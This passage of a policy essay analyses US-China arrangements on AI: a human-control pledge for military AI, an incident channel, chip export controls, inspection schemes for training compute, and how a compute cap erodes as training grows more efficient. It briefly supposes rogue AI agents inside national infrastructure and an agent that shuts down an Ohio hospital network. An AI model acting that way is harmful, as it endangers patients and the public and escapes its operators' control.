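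Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry spoke more generally of keeping the technology under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rule would be hard to monitor because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in every decision, and an inspector would have to judge whether that involvement was enough.

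The AI dialogue was a separate meeting. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, and Abiri's (2026) *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* still described it on 24 November as due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

### Why a warning is not verification

An incident channel carries only what the sender knows and chooses to pass on. A quick call could still prevent a disaster, but only if the other government believes it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that rogue AI agents inside its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack.

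Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital network in Ohio, and American officials trace it to a Chinese data centre. They think there is a 20 per cent chance that the shutdown was deliberate. Beijing then sends a message calling it an accident. A government would certainly send that message after an accident, but it would also send it after an attack, say nine times out of ten, so the officials should still put the chance of an attack at about 18 per cent. Now suppose that Beijing also lets investigators examine the computer logs, and that a false story would survive their examination only one time in ten. If the story survives, the chance of an attack falls to about 2 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from the examination, which the September agreement does not provide for.

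The governments may also have little to report. No US federal law explicitly requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to 李 and 赫德林 in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord commits companies to identify and fix safety problems, but not to notify a regulator. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, though it has no power to regulate. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries first need domestic reporting rules and must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other.

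They have not published such a threshold. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. An agent that broke in but did no damage would meet the first test but not the second. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Press accounts of the September agreement mention no end date or review date for the channel.

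The missing end date matters less than it would for a peacekeeping force. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, and in September 1971 they agreed, with no time limit, to notify each other of nuclear accidents. Eight months later they signed their first treaty limits on missile defences and an interim freeze on long-range missiles. Negotiations on those limits had begun in 1969, so the notification agreement did not bring them about, but it evidently did not reduce the pressure enough to stop the two governments from finishing them.

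### Chips, the lead and limits

At least three disputes lie outside the channel, and the oldest is over chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The change took effect on the day of the meeting. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but China's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

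The second dispute is over the American lead. In September, Trump put it at a year or more and said of sharing technology, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The same reasoning would rule out inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, each government expects time to improve its position. In the earlier model, parties with that expectation hold out for better terms even when delay is fairly painful, and at present neither government is suffering much from the lack of a limit on AI.

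Trump has been inconsistent on limits. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. At the summit itself he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he means rules that each country writes for itself, which would need no inspectors. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

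Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should manage disagreements they cannot resolve immediately, so that conflicts do not escalate (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Critics of standing monitors fear that both sides will learn to live with a dispute in this way. But the channel can hardly be the cause, because it barely exists and each government's reasons for refusing to settle are older. A working channel might later relieve some of the pressure to settle. The two governments share few concerns besides fear of an accident, and if a hotline made an accident seem less likely to end in war, they could have less reason to discuss anything harder.

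The two governments have been willing to accept end dates in trade. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China's suspension of a ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States was due to expire in late November. Each government would lose something the other controls if these arrangements lapsed, but neither faces similar pressure to return to talks on AI.

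### What inspectors could check

Most designs for inspecting AI start with chips. A company can carry a finished model out of the building on a drive, but training one of the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of power.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a three-part scheme. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which inspectors could retrieve later. Developers would keep records detailed enough to prove which training run had produced each snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly collect enough to train a large model.

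The first two parts need little inspection. Suppose a country has declared 10,000 chips and is secretly using 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. An inspector who checks 50 chips at random has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of missing all 1,000 (0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times). But if the run uses undeclared chips in a building the inspector doesn't know about, checking every declared chip would find nothing, so the scheme depends on the third part. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iran, where exiles, not inspectors, revealed the hidden sites.

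Some of the technology needed to verify AI agreements does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal methods are not feasible, but argue that giving inspectors more access can often replace them. If there is no technical way to verify what a chip has been used for, a government could let foreign inspectors into the data centre. This makes verification possible sooner, if the host accepts much more intrusive inspections. It also makes it harder to keep the inspectors in place, because a host worried about its secrets has a reason to send them home.

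*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes a six-layer design for verifying AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, intended to avoid relying on any one method. One layer consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protection programmes. Baker and colleagues believe states could eventually verify compliance this way without giving up confidential information, though many of the devices still have to be built and tested against determined cheats.

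If each of the six layers has a 40 per cent chance of missing a violation, and the layers fail independently, all six will miss it only 0.4 per cent of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, however. A government that frightens its engineers into silence may defeat all three human layers at once. If it does, the other three will all miss the violation 6.4 per cent of the time.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), from the Oxford Martin School, argues that states could check many kinds of AI agreement without waiting for speculative technology. If so, the lack of inspectors has more to do with politics than engineering. Even with perfect equipment, inspectors would have no limit to verify today, because Trump and Xi have not agreed on one.

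### Rivals or an international agency

Arms control offers two main models for who should inspect. Americans and Russians inspected each other under the INF Treaty and its successors. An international agency inspects many countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspectors from a rival state, such as an American team in a Chinese data centre, would have a strong incentive to look hard, and their government would not need to trust anyone else's report. But they would also have a strong incentive to steal secrets, which are much easier to pick up in a data centre than at a missile base. An agency with staff from many countries could limit what each inspector sees and report only whether a country had complied. However, its governing board might argue for years over how to respond to a violation, as happened with Iran.

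Mutual inspection also depends more directly on relations between the two governments. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The two governments agreed on the full extension in early 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. The deadline made them act, but only to keep the old limits for longer. Russia suspended its participation two years later, and the extension ran out in February 2026.

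### Should the inspectors be permanent?

There are good practical reasons for a standing body. Few people know how to examine a large AI system, and a government that dismissed them every two years would have trouble hiring them back. Inspectors also need to know how many chips a country bought, moved and scrapped over several years to tell whether it has hidden any, and a gap in those records may be impossible to fill later. The technology changes so quickly that inspectors trained on one generation of chips would soon need new equipment and skills.

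Permanent inspectors could also give early warning. They might notice, well before a country broke any rule, that it was building far more computing capacity than its declared projects needed. Inspectors who came only after an accusation would have no baseline to compare their findings with.

The main danger is that a permanent inspectorate could turn a partial bargain into a lasting one. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs but left export controls alone. Washington would have the limit it wanted and keep its advantage in chips. Chinese officials could reasonably object to letting foreigners count their chips forever while the United States restricted how many they could buy. They might demand an end date to keep some leverage over the controls, much as Egypt used short mandates to press for the return of Sinai. American officials would see that date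 as a threat to the inspections.

Politicians could also cite the inspectors as a reason not to go further, as AI companies have done with evaluators, even if the inspectors covered only the part of the problem that was easy to agree on.

One answer is to keep the inspectors in place while revising the rules they check. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has no end date, but its members must reassess their controls at least every four years. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds all members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, and in 2019 its members added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of chemicals it controls.

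This would be harder to copy between two rivals. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI, and in a treaty with only two members, a majority requires both to agree. What happens when they fail to agree would therefore matter more than how often they meet.

### A compute cap that stops binding

A hypothetical treaty shows why. Two governments want to prevent anyone from training a certain kind of dangerous model. Training one would currently take 800 units of computing, so they cap every training run at 100 to leave a wide margin. A permanent inspectorate checks the chips, and both countries comply.

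Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Suppose that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year.

| Years after signing | Cap | Computing needed for the dangerous model | Inspectors' finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 800 | Full compliance |
| 1 | 100 | 400 | Full compliance |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | Full compliance |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | Full compliance |
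| 4 | 100 | 50 | Full compliance |

After three years, either country can train the dangerous model legally. The inspectors have done their job perfectly, and their reports have not changed.

If the requirement starts at *D*, the cap is *C*, and the requirement halves every *h* months, the cap stops preventing the dangerous model after

*T* = *h* × log₂(*D*/*C*)

months. Here *D*/*C* is 8, which is three halvings. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At eight months the cap would last two years, and across the range it would last between 15 and 42 months. A stricter cap does not buy much time. Cutting it from 100 to 50 adds only one more halving, or eight months at the central estimate.

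If AI speeds up research, as METR found at Anthropic, *h* will shrink. Suppose *h* is twelve months in the first year and six months after that. The dangerous model then needs 400 units after one year, 200 after eighteen months and 100 after two years, so the cap fails a year earlier than the governments planned.

To keep the original margin, the two states would have to lower the cap to 12.5 units by the end of the third year. One state, Fast, is about to overtake the other, Slow, and wants to keep training. Slow wants the lower cap. Their behavior depends on what the treaty provides if they cannot agree.

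If the cap of 100 stays until both vote to change it, Fast can refuse any change. It is then free to train the dangerous model and receives a certificate of compliance every year. This version best fits the fear about standing monitors, although the permanence of the cap, more than that of the inspectors, lets Fast wait.

If the cap expires after three years, Slow is in an even weaker position. Without a new agreement there will be no limit, which worries Slow much more than Fast. Slow may have to offer something, such as access to chips, to keep a cap that no longer works. The end of the enrichment limits would have put Iran's opponents in a similar position.

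The treaty could instead halve the cap every year unless both governments agree to stop. Fast would then have to ask for a change, and Slow could demand better safeguards in return. The inspectors would stay throughout, and the deadline would apply only to the permission to train. Fast might accept this schedule at the outset if neither country knew which would be ahead in three years. That may be too much to hope for when the United States is confident of its lead and China is eager to catch up. Fast could also withdraw from the treaty, so the schedule would hold only if leaving would hurt Fast more than complying.

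An automatic schedule can also be too strict. If the requirement halved only every two years, the dangerous model would still need about 283 units after three years. The scheduled cap of 12.5 would be nearly 23 times lower, although the governments had thought a factor of eight was enough. Both governments would be giving up useful research for little extra safety and would be more tempted to cheat or leave.

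The governments could avoid this by adjusting the cap to measured progress, but they would then need a way to measure training efficiency. Counting chips reveals little about how a company trains its models, so inspectors would have to study the training methods, which companies guard closely. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the causes of its acceleration because rivals could learn from it. American and Chinese inspectors would probably get less if they asked each other's companies for the same evidence.

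Greater efficiency also makes cheating easier to hide. If the dangerous model needed 80,000 chips when the governments signed the treaty, it would need 10,000 three years later, and a country could fit those into a much smaller building. To keep the same chance of finding a secret site, the inspectors would have to search more places or track chips more closely. The governments would then have to renegotiate the inspectors' access as well as the cap.
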